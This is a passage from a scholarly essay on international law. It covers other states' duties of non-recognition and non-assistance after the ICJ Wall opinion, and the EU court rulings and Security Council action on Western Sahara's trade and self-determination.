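Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. The Commission's commentary also requires that the helper intend to facilitate the act. For example, a government that sells fuel to a foreign army is responsible if it knows the army will use the fuel to burn villages and sells it for that purpose, but not if it doesn't know about that use.

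Articles 40 and 41 apply only to graver breaches, but they bind states that had no part in them. Under Article 40, the wrongdoer must have broken an obligation arising from a peremptory norm, and the breach must be serious, meaning a gross or systematic failure to comply. Article 41 then gives all other states three duties. They must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, must not recognise as lawful a situation created by the breach, and must not help to maintain that situation. The duty not to help covers later conduct than Article 16 does. An outside state that did not support an invasion can still break Article 41 years later by helping the invader run the territory. Article 41 does not mention knowledge of the breach, because the Commission thought it hardly conceivable that a government would fail to notice a serious one.

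The Commission was less sure of the duty to cooperate than of the duties to abstain. It conceded in its commentary that existing law might not contain a duty to cooperate, and that the first paragraph of Article 41 might develop the law rather than record it.

Article 48 turns the passage on *erga omnes* obligations in *Barcelona Traction* into a working rule. If a state breaches an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, any other state may hold it responsible, even one that suffered no injury. The complaining state may demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and repair the damage for the benefit of the victims, who may be a people. The articles leave open whether the complaining state may also take countermeasures. Article 48 does not require any state to complain.

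The Commission therefore distinguished *erga omnes* status, which lets outsiders act, from a serious breach of a peremptory norm, which requires them to act, or at least to abstain. The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments' attention in a resolution of 12 December 2001 (quoted in Tams 2002), so they are binding only where they match custom.

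### From the breach to four duties

In 2002 Israel began to build a barrier of fences, ditches and concrete, which it said would protect its civilians from attacks. Much of the route ran inside the West Bank rather than along the Green Line, the armistice line of 1949. In October 2003, after a veto in the Security Council, 144 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that condemned the construction as unlawful. In December the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed from the construction.

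The International Court of Justice answered on 9 July 2004 with *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall*, usually called the Wall opinion. Israel objected to the request, but an advisory proceeding does not need a state's consent. The Court found that the wall and the permits and closures that went with it violated human rights law and humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and occupation. It also found a breach of the Palestinians' right to self-determination, because the wall risked becoming permanent, which would be equivalent to annexation, and together with earlier measures it severely impeded their exercise of that right. The Court said Israel had to stop building, dismantle the parts inside the territory, repeal the related laws, and return the land it had seized or pay for it.

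The Court turned to other states in paragraph 154. In paragraph 155 it said that the *erga omnes* obligations Israel had broken were to respect Palestinian self-determination and to follow certain rules of humanitarian law. It cited *Barcelona Traction* for the point that all states have a legal interest in such obligations. In paragraph 156 it recalled its description of self-determination in the East Timor case and quoted the 1970 declaration on friendly relations, under which every state has a duty to promote self-determination and to help the United Nations do so. In paragraph 157 it explained that the basic rules of humanitarian law bind even states that have not ratified the treaties containing them. In paragraph 158 it relied on Article 1 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, whose parties undertake to respect the Convention and to "ensure respect" for it. The Court concluded that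 every party, even one outside the conflict, must see that others comply.

In paragraph 159, the Court then states four duties, "given the character and the importance of the rights and obligations involved". The table lists each duty with the ground the Court had given for it.

| Duty | Who owes it | Ground laid in paragraphs 155 to 158 | In the operative clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to recognise the illegal situation that the wall created | All states | *Erga omnes* character | Yes |
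| Not to give aid or assistance in maintaining that situation | All states | *Erga omnes* character | Yes |
| To see that any impediment to self-determination resulting from the wall comes to an end | All states | The 1970 declaration's duty to promote self-determination | No |
| To ensure that Israel complies with humanitarian law | Parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention | Article 1 of the Convention | Yes |

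Finally, in paragraph 160, the International Court of Justice said that the United Nations, especially the General Assembly and the Security Council, should consider what further action was needed to end the illegal situation. As in 1971, the Court left it to them to decide how.

The reasoning has a gap between paragraphs 155 and 159, because having a legal interest does not by itself create a duty. For the two active duties, the Court cited texts that mention obligations. For non-recognition and non-assistance, it offered only the *erga omnes* label. It had no Security Council decision to rely on, as it had in 1971, and it did not cite Article 41, which contains both duties in nearly the same words.

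The duty to see that impediments end is also missing from the operative clause, the numbered conclusions on which the judges vote, and the Court did not explain why. The Court's summary at the head of the opinion calls this an obligation for all states, while paragraph 159 uses the softer phrase "it is also for all States". Perhaps the judges saw it as collective work and thought the clause addressed to the United Nations covered it. That would make sense, because no single government could make Israel take down the wall, and a literal duty to "see to it" that the impediment ends would hold each state responsible for a result it could not secure. The whole opinion is advisory, so including the duty would not have made it binding. But a government that wants to do as little as possible can point out that the judges never voted on it.

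The judges adopted the clause on outsiders' duties by thirteen votes to two. The clauses on the wall's illegality and on Israel's own duties passed by fourteen to one. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, voted against all of them because he thought the Court lacked the facts it needed and should have declined the request, so little can be inferred from his vote about what he thought outsiders owed. Only Pieter Kooijmans, the Dutch judge, accepted that the wall was illegal but voted against the clause on outsiders' duties. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, voted for that clause but disagreed with the reasons for it.

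### Higgins on *erga omnes* obligations

Higgins wrote in her separate opinion that lawyers often invoke the *Barcelona Traction* passage for "more than it can bear", and that the Court had now done so too. She argued that the passage was about which states have standing to bring a claim and had nothing to do with imposing substantive obligations on third parties. The text of *Barcelona Traction* supports her, since the Court wrote there of a legal interest, not a duty.

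Higgins nevertheless thought it "self-evident" that outsiders should neither recognise nor assist an illegal situation. In her view, the duty follows from an authoritative finding of illegality. The Security Council had made such a finding on Namibia, and the Court had held that findings of this kind must have consequences. In 2004 the Court itself made the finding, in an advisory opinion, but Higgins thought the Court's position as the principal judicial organ of the United Nations suggested the same result.

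Her criticism of the majority is more convincing than her alternative. Article 25 of the Charter made the Council's finding about Namibia binding, and no comparable provision covers advisory opinions. Her account also sets no threshold of seriousness, so the duty to withhold recognition and assistance would apply to a minor breach of a fisheries treaty as much as to an annexation, once the Court had found either illegal. And it makes outsiders' duties depend on a ruling that may come late or never. Israel had been building the wall for about two years when the Court gave its opinion, and her account leaves unclear what a foreign company's government owed the Palestinians in the meantime.

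Abdul Koroma, the judge from Sierra Leone, suggested another source. Palestine, like Namibia, had been a League of Nations mandate, and he wrote that the international community still held a "sacred trust" on behalf of its people, which obliged it not to recognise any unilateral change in the territory's status. This explains why outsiders might owe Palestinians something even without a Council decision, but not why they would owe anything to peoples whose land was never a mandate, such as the East Timorese.

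Higgins and Kooijmans also doubted that the wall breached the right to self-determination. Higgins pointed out that the Palestinians would not have exercised that right even without the wall, and she thought the real obstacle was the failure of both sides to move together towards a settlement. But the Court had not claimed that the wall was the only obstacle. Kooijmans's doubt is harder to answer. He accepted that the wall impeded the exercise of the right, but not that every impediment is a breach. Attacks on Israeli civilians had also set back Palestinian aspirations, he wrote, and he asked whether they too breached the right and, if so, who had committed the breach. The Court had given no test for telling an impediment from a violation, and outsiders need one because their duties begin only when there is a violation. The gap mattered less in this case than it might in another, since both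 judges agreed that Israel had broken humanitarian law.

### Kooijmans and the wall as a fact

*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* gives three reasons for his vote against the clause. The General Assembly had not asked what other states must do, whereas that was the whole question in the Namibia case. The Court's reasoning did not persuade him. And apart from the duty of non-assistance, which he supported, he could not tell what governments were expected to do or stop doing under the clause.

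He admitted to "considerable difficulty" in understanding why one state's violation of an *erga omnes* obligation should necessarily create an obligation for other states. The nearest explanation he could find was Article 41. Without deciding whether *erga omnes* obligations and obligations under peremptory norms were the same, he assumed for the sake of argument that violating either had the same consequences, then examined how much of the clause Article 41 could support.

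In his view, the duty to cooperate did not support it, because Article 41 calls for a joint effort by all states, not a separate task for each. The clause addressed to the United Nations already covered that joint effort.

Kooijmans had more trouble with the duty of non-recognition. The Commission's commentary illustrates it with Japan's seizure of Manchuria, Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, South Africa's claim to Namibia, Rhodesia's unilateral declaration of independence, and the Bantustans, the nominally independent homelands that South Africa created for its black population. In each case, Kooijmans observed, someone had formally or almost formally proclaimed a new legal status and wanted other states to accept it, which they could refuse to do. But a wall is a physical object, and he had "great difficulty" in understanding what the duty not to recognise "an illegal fact" involves. Besides,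 144 states had already condemned the construction, and none of the governments that abstained or voted against, apart from Israel, had done so because they thought it lawful. He concluded that the duty had no real substance.

He was right that the duty required almost no government to change its behaviour in July 2004. But besides building the wall, Israel had issued orders that closed the land between it and the Green Line to Palestinians without permits, and others that took land for the construction. A foreign court or company could be asked to treat those orders as valid, for instance if someone offered it an interest in the land. Israel had also assured the world that the wall was temporary and not a border. The judges feared it would become one, and non-recognition forbids outsiders to accept that change if it comes. A duty can matter even when everybody already complies with it, because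 governments change their minds, as Australia did over East Timor.

Kooijmans questioned whether states have a duty to ensure that other states comply with humanitarian law. He relied on the Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven, who had searched the records of the 1949 conference and found no sign that delegates meant "ensure respect" to refer to other states. They seemed to mean a government's duty to make its own people respect the Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross had long taken the broader view in its commentaries, but those are not authoritative. The Court had relied on the provision in 1986, when it held that the United States must not encourage armed groups in Nicaragua to violate humanitarian law. Kooijmans replied that a duty not to encourage violations is very different from a positive duty to secure compliance. He wrote that he did not know whether the broad reading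 was correct, that the Court had given no argument for it, and that he could think of little an individual state could do under it beyond making diplomatic protests.

The duty of non-assistance survived all of this criticism, and it is the easiest for a government to apply. A state that pays for a section of the wall, or supplies equipment for it, helps maintain the situation. Kooijmans would have added a reminder that humanitarian aid to the wall's victims is important, similar to the exception the Court had made for Namibia's inhabitants.

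### Peremptory status as the source

Most defenders of the clause accept Higgins's point about *erga omnes* obligations but derive the duties from the peremptory status of the rules that Israel broke. They argue that the Court relied on that status without naming it. Pezzano (2026), in *Legal Consequences of Breaches of Peremptory Norms in the ICJ's Advisory Opinions*, collects the arguments and endorses this view. James Crawford, who guided the 2001 articles to completion, also held it, calling the Court's words about character and importance "an elliptical reference" to peremptory norms.

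An obligation is *erga omnes* if a state owes it to everyone, and a rule is peremptory if it ranks above ordinary law. Every peremptory norm produces *erga omnes* obligations, but most writers think that some *erga omnes* obligations come from ordinary rules. For example, states owe some duties concerning the high seas or the deep seabed to everyone because no single state owns those spaces, but those duties do not necessarily rank above ordinary law.

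A rule's peremptory status gives a reason for outsiders' duties that its *erga omnes* status does not. States may not depart from a peremptory norm by agreement or practice. Historically, conquerors gained good title to land largely because other governments came to accept it. If outsiders were free to recognise an annexation, enough of them could together make it lawful, and their practice would override a norm that practice is not supposed to be able to change. A duty of non-recognition prevents this. The case for non-assistance is similar but looser, since helping an occupier prolongs the unlawful situation without making it lawful. *Erga omnes* status entitles a state to complain about a breach, and no such contradiction arises if the state chooses not to.

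This is a good argument about what the law ought to be, and probably about what it is, but it is weaker as an account of what the judges meant in 2004. In one common version, only peremptory norms create these duties, and the Court found these duties, so it must have had peremptory norms in mind. This assumes the first premise, which critics of the view deny. The argument from the phrase "character and importance" is also weak. In *Barcelona Traction* the Court had already used the importance of the rights to explain *erga omnes* obligations. The Wall opinion adds the word "character", which might refer to peremptory status or might just repeat the reference to *erga omnes* character four paragraphs earlier.

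Iain Scobbie, whom Pezzano quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from the separate opinions. Since Higgins and Kooijmans both raised the problem, he assumes that the judges discussed it in private. The majority still kept its wording, so it presumably believed that *erga omnes* obligations do impose duties on others. But judges who have to agree on a single text may leave a phrase vague because they agree on the result and not on the reason. The Court also had a habit of avoiding the term "peremptory". It did not clearly apply it to any rule until 2006, when it applied it to the prohibition of genocide, so its silence in 2004 need not mean that it had considered and rejected the idea.

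Some lawyers think that a sufficiently grave breach of an *erga omnes* obligation is enough to give other states duties. In 2005 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution at Kraków under which a "widely acknowledged grave breach" of such an obligation requires other states to try to end it and forbids them to recognise the result. The resolution does not mention peremptory norms, but it retains a threshold of gravity, as Article 40 does. The Wall opinion neither mentions peremptory norms nor sets a threshold of gravity. The Court never asked whether Israel's breaches were gross or systematic. It could easily have found that they were, but a reader who takes paragraph 159 literally could conclude that any breach of an *erga omnes* obligation, however small, gives every state duties.

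The dispute matters less for self-determination than for other rights, because the Commission treats self-determination as peremptory and the Court treats respect for it as an obligation *erga omnes*. Under both accounts, outsiders have duties to a people under foreign occupation even without an order from the Security Council, which answers the question left open by Namibia and East Timor. The choice between the accounts determines how serious a breach must be to create these duties, and whether they extend to rules that protect something other than the most basic interests of individuals and peoples.

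### The 2022 conclusions and the 2025 climate opinion

The International Law Commission returned to the subject in its draft conclusions on peremptory norms, completed in 2022. Under Conclusion 2, these norms protect the fundamental values of the international community and rank above other rules. Conclusion 17 confirms that they give rise to *erga omnes* obligations, in which all states have a legal interest, though the commentary explains that not all *erga omnes* obligations arise from peremptory norms. Conclusion 19 attaches the three duties of Article 41 to serious breaches of peremptory norms. The annex, a non-exhaustive list of such norms, includes the right to self-determination.

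In its commentary the Commission also addressed the awkward fact that the Court had never tied the outsiders' duties to peremptory norms. It wrote, cautiously, that because the two categories overlap so much, the deduction that the Court had been referring to peremptory norms was "not unwarranted". The evidence is also somewhat circular. In 2004 the Court announced duties that closely resembled Article 41, without citing it, and in 2022 the Commission cited the Court's opinions to support duties it had itself drafted in 2001. Neither institution offered much proof that governments accept the duties.

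Governments were unenthusiastic about the conclusions. The International Law Commission (2022) recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and ensure that they were widely distributed. The Assembly could not agree on a response that year and postponed the matter. A draft resolution of the UN General Assembly (2023) took note of the conclusions and, in the next paragraph, of the range of comments governments had made about them.

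In 2024 the Court described self-determination as peremptory in cases of foreign occupation, but it again based outsiders' duties on the *erga omnes* character of the obligations that Israel had broken. Judge Sarah Cleveland thought the Court was right to do so and was following its own earlier cases. Judge Dire Tladi, who had been the Commission's rapporteur on peremptory norms before he joined the Court, wrote that such an approach would rest on "a complete miscomprehension" of how the two concepts relate. He conceded that *erga omnes* obligations might create duties for outsiders, but he found almost no support for that idea among states or scholars, and he thought the Court could not adopt it without explaining it. He also warned that it would cause trouble in a later case.

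About a year later, on 23 July 2025, the Court gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. According to Pezzano, it held that duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, in particular the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, are obligations *erga omnes*. The Court relied on the 2022 commentary's passage on *erga omnes* obligations that do not come from peremptory norms. Citing Article 48 for the first time, it added that any state may hold another responsible for breaching such customary duties. But it did not find that a breach requires other states to withhold recognition or assistance, or to cooperate in ending it.

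If *erga omnes* character were enough to create those duties, as the earlier opinions seemed to assume, they should have appeared in the climate opinion as well. Tladi wrote in a declaration that the Court had run into the incoherence in its own case law and carried on as if all was well. Pezzano views the omission more favourably. He thinks it confirms that the duties in the Wall opinion and its successors came from peremptory norms, since the duties appear when, and only when, such norms are involved.

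There are other possible explanations for the omission. The Court was describing obligations in general and found no particular state in breach, whereas in 2004 it was addressing a specific violation. Non-recognition hardly applies to emissions, because a state that burns too much coal is not claiming a territory or a legal status that others could refuse to accept. Kooijmans's question about recognising a fact would be even harder to answer for carbon dioxide than for a wall. The Court did find a duty to cooperate on climate change, but it based this on separate rules of environmental law, not on another state's breach.

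None of this explains why the Court left out non-assistance. One government can plainly help another break its climate obligations, for instance by funding a power station that it knows will breach them. If any breach of an *erga omnes* obligation barred outsiders from helping to maintain the results, the Court would naturally have said so in a general account of legal consequences. The omission is therefore real evidence for the peremptory view, although only from silence. It also counts against the scholar Matthias Goldmann's defence of the 2024 reasoning, in which he argued partly that anyone was unlikely to find an *erga omnes* rule that was not peremptory.

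Some scholars still read the climate opinion more broadly and argue that non-recognition remains available for climate breaches because the Court did not exclude it. Pezzano rejects this reading but accepts that the Court's language leaves room for it. The Court could settle the question by expressly tying outsiders' duties to serious breaches of peremptory norms, but it has not yet done so.

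## Trade and treaties with Western Sahara

Lawyers still disagree about where outsiders' duties come from, but EU courts in Luxembourg have had to decide how a people's right to self-determination affects trade in goods such as tomatoes. The European Union buys farm produce and fish from Western Sahara under agreements with Morocco, which controls most of the territory and claims all of it. Polisario, the Sahrawi independence movement, has challenged such agreements in the EU courts since 2012. Portugal's case over East Timor had failed for lack of a third state's consent, but Polisario was challenging decisions of EU institutions, which the judges could strike down without Morocco's consent.

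### Who controls the territory

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 4 October 2024*, Spain told the United Nations on 26 February 1976 that it was leaving Western Sahara and no longer considered itself responsible for it. Polisario proclaimed the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic the next day. In April Morocco and Mauritania divided the land between them, six months after the International Court of Justice found that neither had historical sovereignty over it. Mauritania gave up its claim in 1979, and Morocco took over Mauritania's share.

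A ceasefire followed in 1991, and the United Nations set up a mission, MINURSO, to help prepare a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco. The two sides never agreed on who could vote, and fighting resumed in 2020. Morocco's army guards a fortified sand wall across the territory, and Polisario holds the land beyond it. The United Nations still lists the territory as non-self-governing, but Morocco has gained diplomatic support. *Morocco tightens its grip on Western Sahara* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over the territory in 2020 in return for steps towards normal relations with Israel. Spain, France and Britain have since backed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan rule.

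Polisario's representative told the Court of Justice that there are about 500,000 Sahrawis, and nobody at the hearing disputed the figure. Half live in refugee camps in Algeria, a quarter in the area under Moroccan control and a quarter elsewhere in the world. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that only 25 per cent of Western Sahara's present inhabitants are of Sahrawi origin.

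### A third party to the agreements

Since 2000 an association agreement has given Moroccan goods favourable tariffs in the EU. It applies to "the territory of the Kingdom of Morocco", and for years European customs officers accepted goods from Western Sahara as Moroccan. In 2012 Polisario brought its first case, against a later agreement that extended the tariff cuts on farm and fish products. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, partly annulled the EU's approval of that agreement in 2015 because EU governments had not checked whether the exports harmed the territory's population.

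In December 2016 the Court of Justice reversed that decision and dismissed Polisario's case, but its reasoning suited Polisario better than the earlier victory had. It held that the agreements had never applied to Western Sahara, so Polisario could not challenge them. Under the principle of self-determination, the territory had a status separate and distinct from that of any state, so "the territory of the Kingdom of Morocco" could not include it.

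The court's other reason was the relative effect of treaties, the rule that a treaty neither binds nor benefits an outside state without that state's consent. The people of Western Sahara are not a state, but the judges treated them as a third party under this rule because they hold a right over the territory. The judges added that it did not matter whether the agreement would harm or benefit the people. Similarly, two companies cannot agree to build on a third company's land without its consent, even if the building would make the land more valuable.

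In February 2018 the court applied the same reasoning to fishing waters, in a case that a British campaign group had started in an English court. The EU's fisheries agreement opened waters under Morocco's sovereignty or jurisdiction to European boats, and the judges held that these did not include the waters off Western Sahara. Both rulings left the EU's treaties with Morocco in force but found that they did not apply to Western Sahara.

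### Consultation and consent

EU governments then negotiated to include the territory again. Under a new trade agreement, in force from 2019, goods from Western Sahara that passed Moroccan customs controls received the same preferences as Moroccan goods. Under its terms, the agreement did not prejudice either side's position on the territory's status. The Commission had also consulted "social, economic and political stakeholders" and reported that most of those who took part were in favour. It considered that it had taken every reasonable and feasible step to find out whether the people consented.

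The General Court annulled the EU's approval of this agreement in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 4 October 2024. It ruled the same day that the 2019 fisheries agreement was also unlawful, as its press release *Western Sahara* (2024) explains. According to Verfassungsblog's *Whose Consent?* (2024), the court had never before annulled an EU act for breaching international law.

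The consultation failed because the Commission had asked the wrong group. The court distinguishes a territory's population, meaning everyone who lives there, from a people, the political unit that holds the right to self-determination. The Commission had consulted current inhabitants, whether or not they belonged to the Sahrawi people, and few people in the Algerian camps could have counted as inhabitants. The distinction makes sense well beyond this case, because if residence were enough, a state that seized a territory could move in its own citizens until they were the majority and then ask them for consent.

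The consultation was also the wrong kind of exercise because it asked people for their opinions without giving them the power to refuse. The court held that EU governments could decide how the people should express consent, but not whether to require it. The governments had relied on a 2002 letter from the United Nations' chief lawyer, which they read as setting different criteria. The court replied that the letter was not law binding on the EU.

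The EU institutions also questioned how many Sahrawis Polisario speaks for, and argued that, in practice, nobody could obtain the people's consent while the conflict lasted. The court still required consent, but it made consent easier to establish.

### Presumed consent and the benefit test

The General Court had said that the people of Western Sahara had to consent explicitly because the trade agreement imposed an obligation on them. The Court of Justice called this a legal error. The agreement changed the people's legal situation by letting Moroccan officials issue certificates for Saharan goods, but it did not require them to do anything. Customary law does not prescribe a form for consent, so the court held that judges may presume consent on two conditions.

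First, the agreement must not impose an obligation on the people. Second, the people itself must receive a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit" from the use of the territory's natural resources, in proportion to how heavily others exploit them. The agreement must also guarantee sustainable use and provide for regular checks that the people receives the benefit. If the agreement meets these conditions, an objection from a movement that claims to represent the people is not enough to overturn the presumption of consent. The people's legitimate representatives can overturn it by proving that the benefit or the checks do not meet these conditions.

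Suppose that exporters earn €100 million in a year from Western Sahara's fish and vegetables, and that an agreement commits €10 million of this to roads and clinics in the territory. These sums are invented, but the population figures follow from the estimates given to the court. If the 125,000 Sahrawis in the Moroccan-controlled area are a quarter of its inhabitants, it has about 500,000 inhabitants, and an equal share is worth €20 each. Sahrawis in the territory then receive €2.5 million in total and other inhabitants receive €7.5 million. The 375,000 Sahrawis in the camps and abroad, who are three-quarters of the Sahrawi people, receive nothing. The agreement fails the test even though every inhabitant gains, because the Sahrawi people's benefit is 2.5 per cent of the export earnings, not 10 per cent, and most of them get none of it.

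Now suppose the €10 million goes to the whole Sahrawi people, including those in the camps, through a fund that independent auditors check every year. That is also €20 each, since there are about as many Sahrawis as inhabitants, but now all of it reaches the holders of the right. If exports double, the fund must grow to about €20 million to stay in proportion. This agreement might pass if it also protects fish stocks and water. The court named no minimum percentage, so nobody can yet say whether €10 million would be "substantial".

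IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, notes in its account of the ruling that the 2019 agreement provided no such benefit. The Timor Gap treaty of 1989 would have failed the same test, because it set aside no money for the East Timorese.

An obvious objection to the test is that benefiting a people is not the same as getting its consent. *Benefit v Consent* (Pelliconi and Odermatt, 2024) contrasts the two in its title. In 2016 the court said the people had to consent to an agreement whether or not it helped them. In 2024 it let a large enough benefit stand in for consent, even against the protest of the movement that the General Assembly had recognised in 1979 as the people's representative. Normally, a generous rent does not turn a landowner's refusal into agreement. The court relied on the Charter principle that the interests of a non-self-governing people are paramount, but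 a people also has an interest in deciding for itself.

The presumption has some merit. Half the people live in camps, and there is no agreed electoral roll. If trade required a vote first, Sahrawis who work in the territory could suffer, a problem the Namibia opinion left largely unsolved. The benefit test at least makes the EU ask what reaches the refugees. The presumption is easier to defend for a fishing season than for a phosphate mine, since fish stocks can recover if the people later object.

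### What the African Court required

Bernard Mornah, the chairman of a Ghanaian political party, sued Benin, Ghana and six other African states in the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears cases under the African Charter of the same name. He accused them of failing to protect the Sahrawi republic, a member of the African Union (AU), after the AU admitted Morocco in 2017. In *Bernard Anbataayela Mornah v. Republic of Benin* (2022), the court held that self-determination imposes both positive and negative obligations on states.

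The judges described those obligations broadly. In a passage that Sahara Reporters (2022) quotes, they wrote that all AU members have a responsibility to find a permanent solution to the occupation and to ensure that the Sahrawi people enjoys its right to self-determination. Members must also "do nothing that would recognise such occupation as legitimate" or impede that right. The judges used the word "occupation" even though Morocco was not a party to the case, whereas the International Court of Justice had declined to judge Indonesia in its absence.

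But the judges found that none of the eight states had broken these duties, and the separate opinion of one judge, Tchikaya (2022), records that they were unanimous on the merits. The EastAfrican's *African court dismisses bid to have Morocco expelled from AU* (2022) adds that Mornah had wanted Morocco out of the Union. The result is easier to understand for the positive duty than for the negative one. Finding a permanent solution takes many governments, so it is hard to show that any one of them has failed. The negative duty is harder because admitting Morocco looks closer to accepting its claims, although a state can belong to the same organisation as another without endorsing its borders.

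### Whether non-recognition has any substance

In 2006 the German international lawyer Stefan Talmon asked in the title of an essay whether the duty of non-recognition was "an obligation without real substance". Judge Kooijmans had raised the same doubt two years earlier about how the duty applied to Israel's wall, since governments seldom call a grave breach lawful anyway.

The Western Sahara cases partly support this. The EU Court accepted that the 2019 trade agreement did not recognise Moroccan sovereignty. If the duty covers only what a government says about a territory's status, the EU had met it with one sentence and could keep importing tomatoes. The African states in *Mornah* had likewise admitted Morocco to their organisation without breaking any duty the African Court was prepared to enforce.

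Non-recognition means much more if outsiders must also treat the territory as separate. They then cannot treat the sea off Western Sahara as Moroccan, even if a fishing licence describes it that way, or treat melons grown in the territory as Moroccan. In another of its October 2024 rulings, the Court of Justice barred Moroccan origin labels on farm produce from the territory, as OKDiario's *El acuerdo UE-Marruecos lleva un año aplicado provisionalmente* (2026) recounts. Rules like these cost importers money and make governments renegotiate treaties. However, the judges relied on self-determination and the law of treaties, not on the duty of non-recognition in Article 41. The rules had practical effect because Polisario could challenge the EU's decisions in a court with the power to annul them.

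Even so, the EU rulings require less of outsiders than the Namibia opinion, which barred treaties that South Africa made in Namibia's name. The EU may make a treaty with Morocco that covers Western Sahara if the benefit is large enough. One likely reason is that the Security Council has never declared Morocco's presence illegal, as it did South Africa's. Another is that the EU judges avoided calling Morocco an occupying power. *The Western Sahara Conflict Back Before the Court of Justice (2024)* criticises them for this.

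### The EU's replacement agreement

The Court of Justice let the trade arrangement continue for twelve months after its ruling. EU governments authorised talks with Morocco only on 10 September 2025, and the two sides signed a replacement in October. According to García (2026), in *Ceuta frena el acuerdo UE-Marruecos sobre productos del Sáhara Occidental*, an article on a pro-Sahrawi blog, the new agreement again gives goods from Western Sahara under Moroccan customs control the same preferences as Moroccan goods. The EU has applied it provisionally since then. By late September 2026 the European Parliament had still not voted on it. García expected a close result after a crisis at Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, had soured relations with Morocco.

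The Commission says the agreement meets the court's conditions, and in August 2026 the German government told its parliament that it agreed. Agence Afrique, whose report favours Morocco, points to a regular monitoring mechanism and rules that identify the region each product comes from. Monitoring is an improvement on 2019. But Agence Afrique says the benefits go to "local populations", and the court held that benefits to the territory's inhabitants are not the same as benefits to the people of Western Sahara. The agreement will be hard to defend unless a proportionate share of the benefits reaches Sahrawis outside the territory, as in the second version of the example.

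Polisario plans to keep using the courts. Its legal working group met in Madrid in September 2026 to review its European cases, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face aux avancées marocaines, le Polisario se réunit en Espagne* (2026) reports. In October, Polisario asked Spanish courts to make Ryanair cancel its flights from Madrid and Lanzarote to Dakhla, a city in the Moroccan-held part of the territory. According to the Irish Times, litigation may be Polisario's most promising route, since it has few military or diplomatic options. The Ryanair case will test whether the 2024 rulings can apply to a private company.

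### The Security Council and the autonomy plan

Morocco and Polisario each gave the United Nations a proposal in April 2007. Morocco offered self-government under its sovereignty, while Polisario wanted a referendum with independence as an option. Polisario sent the Security Council an expanded version of its proposal in 2025, Ghali's *Proposal of the Frente POLISARIO for a mutually acceptable political solution*. On 31 October 2025 the Council adopted *Resolution 2797 (2025)*, which called for talks "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal". The resolution passed by eleven votes to none with three abstentions, and Algeria, Polisario's host and main supporter, did not take part in the vote.

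The same paragraph calls for a mutually acceptable solution that provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara. The campaign group Western Sahara Resource Watch cites this in *UN's Western Sahara vote raises more questions than it answers* to argue that the Council had not abandoned its old aim. The American representative read the text differently, calling Morocco's plan the "only basis" for a solution, according to the meeting record, *The situation concerning Western Sahara* (2025).

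A year later the United States proposed a resolution based on its reading. The draft would have affirmed that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was the "only feasible solution" to negotiate, and replaced MINURSO with a political mission that would no longer prepare for a referendum. Russia vetoed it on 30 October 2026, and Russia's own proposal to extend MINURSO for a year won only three votes, according to the Associated Press report *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Boston 25 News, 2026). MINURSO's mandate lapsed the next day. El Español's *Marruecos recibe al embajador de EEUU ante la ONU* (2026) reports that its staff must leave by 31 January 2027.

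Talks have stalled as well. Morocco's ambassador told the General Assembly that Morocco, Algeria and Polisario had met twice in Washington and once in Madrid, and had drafted documents but not reached agreement. El Español's *Marruecos declara ante la ONU que Argelia planteó desarmar al Frente Polisario* (2026), which reports his account, adds that Polisario has ordered a general mobilisation. Morocco's royal office declared the United Nations process "suspended" but promised to keep the ceasefire, according to KBC's *Morocco welcomes historic turning point for Moroccan Sahara* (2026). The Secretary-General disagrees that the process is suspended, and his envoy is still working. In a statement carried by Pan-African News Wire's *Western Sahara* (2026), he said that MINURSO's departure "does not abrogate" the people's right to self-determination.

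### Whether the Council may favour one outcome

The Security Council's defenders can point out that the Charter lets it recommend terms for settling a dispute, and that a mediator who may never back a proposal is not much use. Self-determination need not end in independence, and the 1975 opinion left some discretion over how to consult a people. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said after the 2026 veto that there are many ways to express a people's will. El Español's *Rusia veta la propuesta de EEUU para renovar la misión* (2026) reports that he also described the harm caused by waiting. In the Algerian camps, about two-thirds of children under five are anaemic and a third have stunted growth.

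But the discretion in the 1975 opinion covers procedure, and the people have the right to choose the outcome. Polisario's representative called the American draft a departure from the law that makes Western Sahara a question of decolonisation, and Algeria had said much the same about the 2025 resolution. The words "mutually acceptable" suit a border dispute between two states, but here they also make a people's status depend on the agreement of the state that holds its land. Morocco can refuse every alternative and remain in the territory while the refugees remain in the camps.

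The law probably allows the Council to recommend an outcome but not to rule out the others. Resolution 2797 can be read as respecting this limit, because it names a starting point and leaves Polisario free to reject the result. The 2026 draft came much closer to crossing it, because a people told by the Council that only one solution is feasible has little left to choose. Under the International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions, a binding Council decision imposing autonomy would have created no obligations to the extent that it conflicted with a peremptory norm.

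The United States had earlier proposed replacing the referendum with a consultation of Sahrawis on the autonomy plan. A vote on that plan could satisfy the law if Sahrawis in the camps took part and a majority against it reopened the question of independence. If a "no" vote left Morocco in control, the vote would resemble South Africa's proposed plebiscite for Namibia, which had no independence option.

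## Chagos and the duty to cooperate with the United Nations

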